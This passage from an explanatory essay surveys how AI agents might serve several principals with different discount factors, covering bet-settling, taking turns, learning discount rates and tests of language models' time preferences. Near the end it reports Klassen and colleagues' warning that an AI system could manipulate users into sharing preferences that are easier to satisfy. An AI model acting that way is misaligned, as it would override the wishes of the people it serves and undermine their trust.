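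Pitis objects that settling bets can produce a poor result when the agent knows more than its principals. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, the bet is worth only 15 units to each owner, and both would do better with half the cake. The objection is strong if the robot can tell the owners this before they agree, because they would then have no reason to bet. It is weaker when nobody knows better, since Alice and Bob both want the bet and no one can show which of them is wrong.

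*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) suggests that people drawing up contracts could negotiate more successfully by making such bets explicit, as long as the loser is still willing to keep the contract afterwards. A principal who has lost most of her weight in the agent's decisions because of a bad forecast has a strong reason to switch the agent off.

### Taking turns

An agent can also serve people with conflicting wishes by satisfying different people at different times. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, call this temporal pluralism and illustrate it with an assistant that books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, the assistant counts how often each friend has had their favourite kind of food and multiplies the five counts. If each friend has had two such dinners, the product is 32. If one has had six and the others one each, it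 is 6, and if anyone has had none, it is zero. The overall score multiplies the products from all the checks, so the assistant has to be fair along the way as well as at the end.

Like Pitis's agent, the assistant needs a memory, because it has to know whose turn it is. Pitis's agent tracks how much influence each principal has left, regardless of what the principal has received. The assistant instead tracks what each friend has received, which is closer to Millner and Heal's argument that Ada had already used most of her share.

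Klassen and colleagues point out that an equal number of turns may not be enough, because people discount the future and some periods may therefore matter more than others. Their score ignores the order of the ten dinners, so the assistant could give impatient friends their turns first and perhaps give patient ones an extra turn later. But people can't take turns on a single decision, such as when to open the wood. Klassen and colleagues' position paper leaves open which way of scoring is best.

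### Where the discount factors come from

Pitis's agent and the agent in Bahmani and colleagues' model are both given the principals' discount factors. A real agent would have to learn these factors by observing or asking people.

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) treats learning a person's preferences as a problem of statistical inference. An observer watches someone act and estimates that person's rewards and discount factor together. Choices usually narrow the discount factor only to a range. If a woman waits a year for 13 units instead of taking 10 now, her annual factor is above about 0.77, but it could be 0.8 or 0.99. If she takes the 10 units, she may be impatient, or the observer may have overestimated how much she would enjoy the later option. The agent could learn more by varying the amounts and delays it offers, but it would still face the problems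 that make choices between sums of money poor evidence of pure time preference.

People asked directly for their discount rates can exaggerate their patience to gain influence over the distant future. Neither Pitis nor Bahmani and colleagues include a safeguard against this.

An assistant built on a language model may choose on a user's behalf without asking, following tendencies it acquired in training. Researchers have therefore started to test how such models choose between earlier and later rewards.

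In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues gave twelve models a series of choices between small payments at different dates and recorded where each model switched to the later one. They repeated the test after telling the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. A model that followed these instructions completely would have changed its implied discount factor by 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close. Some others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future.

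None of the models changed its choices when told that it was a person in Iran, the United States or Europe. Mazyaki and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming, but it may be a good thing, because most of the variation in patience lies within countries and an assistant that guessed a user's patience from her nationality would often be wrong. The two models that did follow instructions chose patiently when told to act as an AI assistant. This is more worrying, because such an assistant might save more for an impatient user than she wants, unless she tells it otherwise.

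Newer models have replaced most of these twelve, but some of the inconsistency remains. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. A consistent chooser should pick the later sum more often when the premium for waiting is higher and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models did not follow this pattern, including several versions built to reason before answering.

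It is unclear whether such tests measure anything like a preference, since a language model has no use for 20 cents now or in four weeks. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's discounting is stable across contexts and comparing it with people's. It also says that AI agents may need different discount functions from those that fit humans. In practice, a principal needs the assistant to apply her discount factor once it knows it. The 2025 results suggest that most of the models tested could not do this reliably, even when plainly instructed to.

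### Changing principals and an arbitrary first date

The models also assume that the principals stay the same. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) explicitly assume a society with fixed members, fixed utilities and one shared discount factor, because acting in people's interests becomes ill-defined if those interests change over time. Historical discounting allows for changing preferences, but someone still has to supply new weights when a new user joins.

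An agent may also influence the preferences it is supposed to serve. Klassen and colleagues warn that an AI system could have an incentive to manipulate people into having similar preferences, because those are easier to satisfy. An agent that serves a patient and an impatient user could make its task easier by persuading one of them to adopt the other's discount rate.

Finally, a software agent's step counter may start on the day someone installs it. If a user reinstalls the agent in the play-or-work example, its counter returns to zero and both objectives have equal weight again. The agent then plays for one more period before it starts to work, so a user who only wanted to play could keep it playing by reinstalling it after every period.
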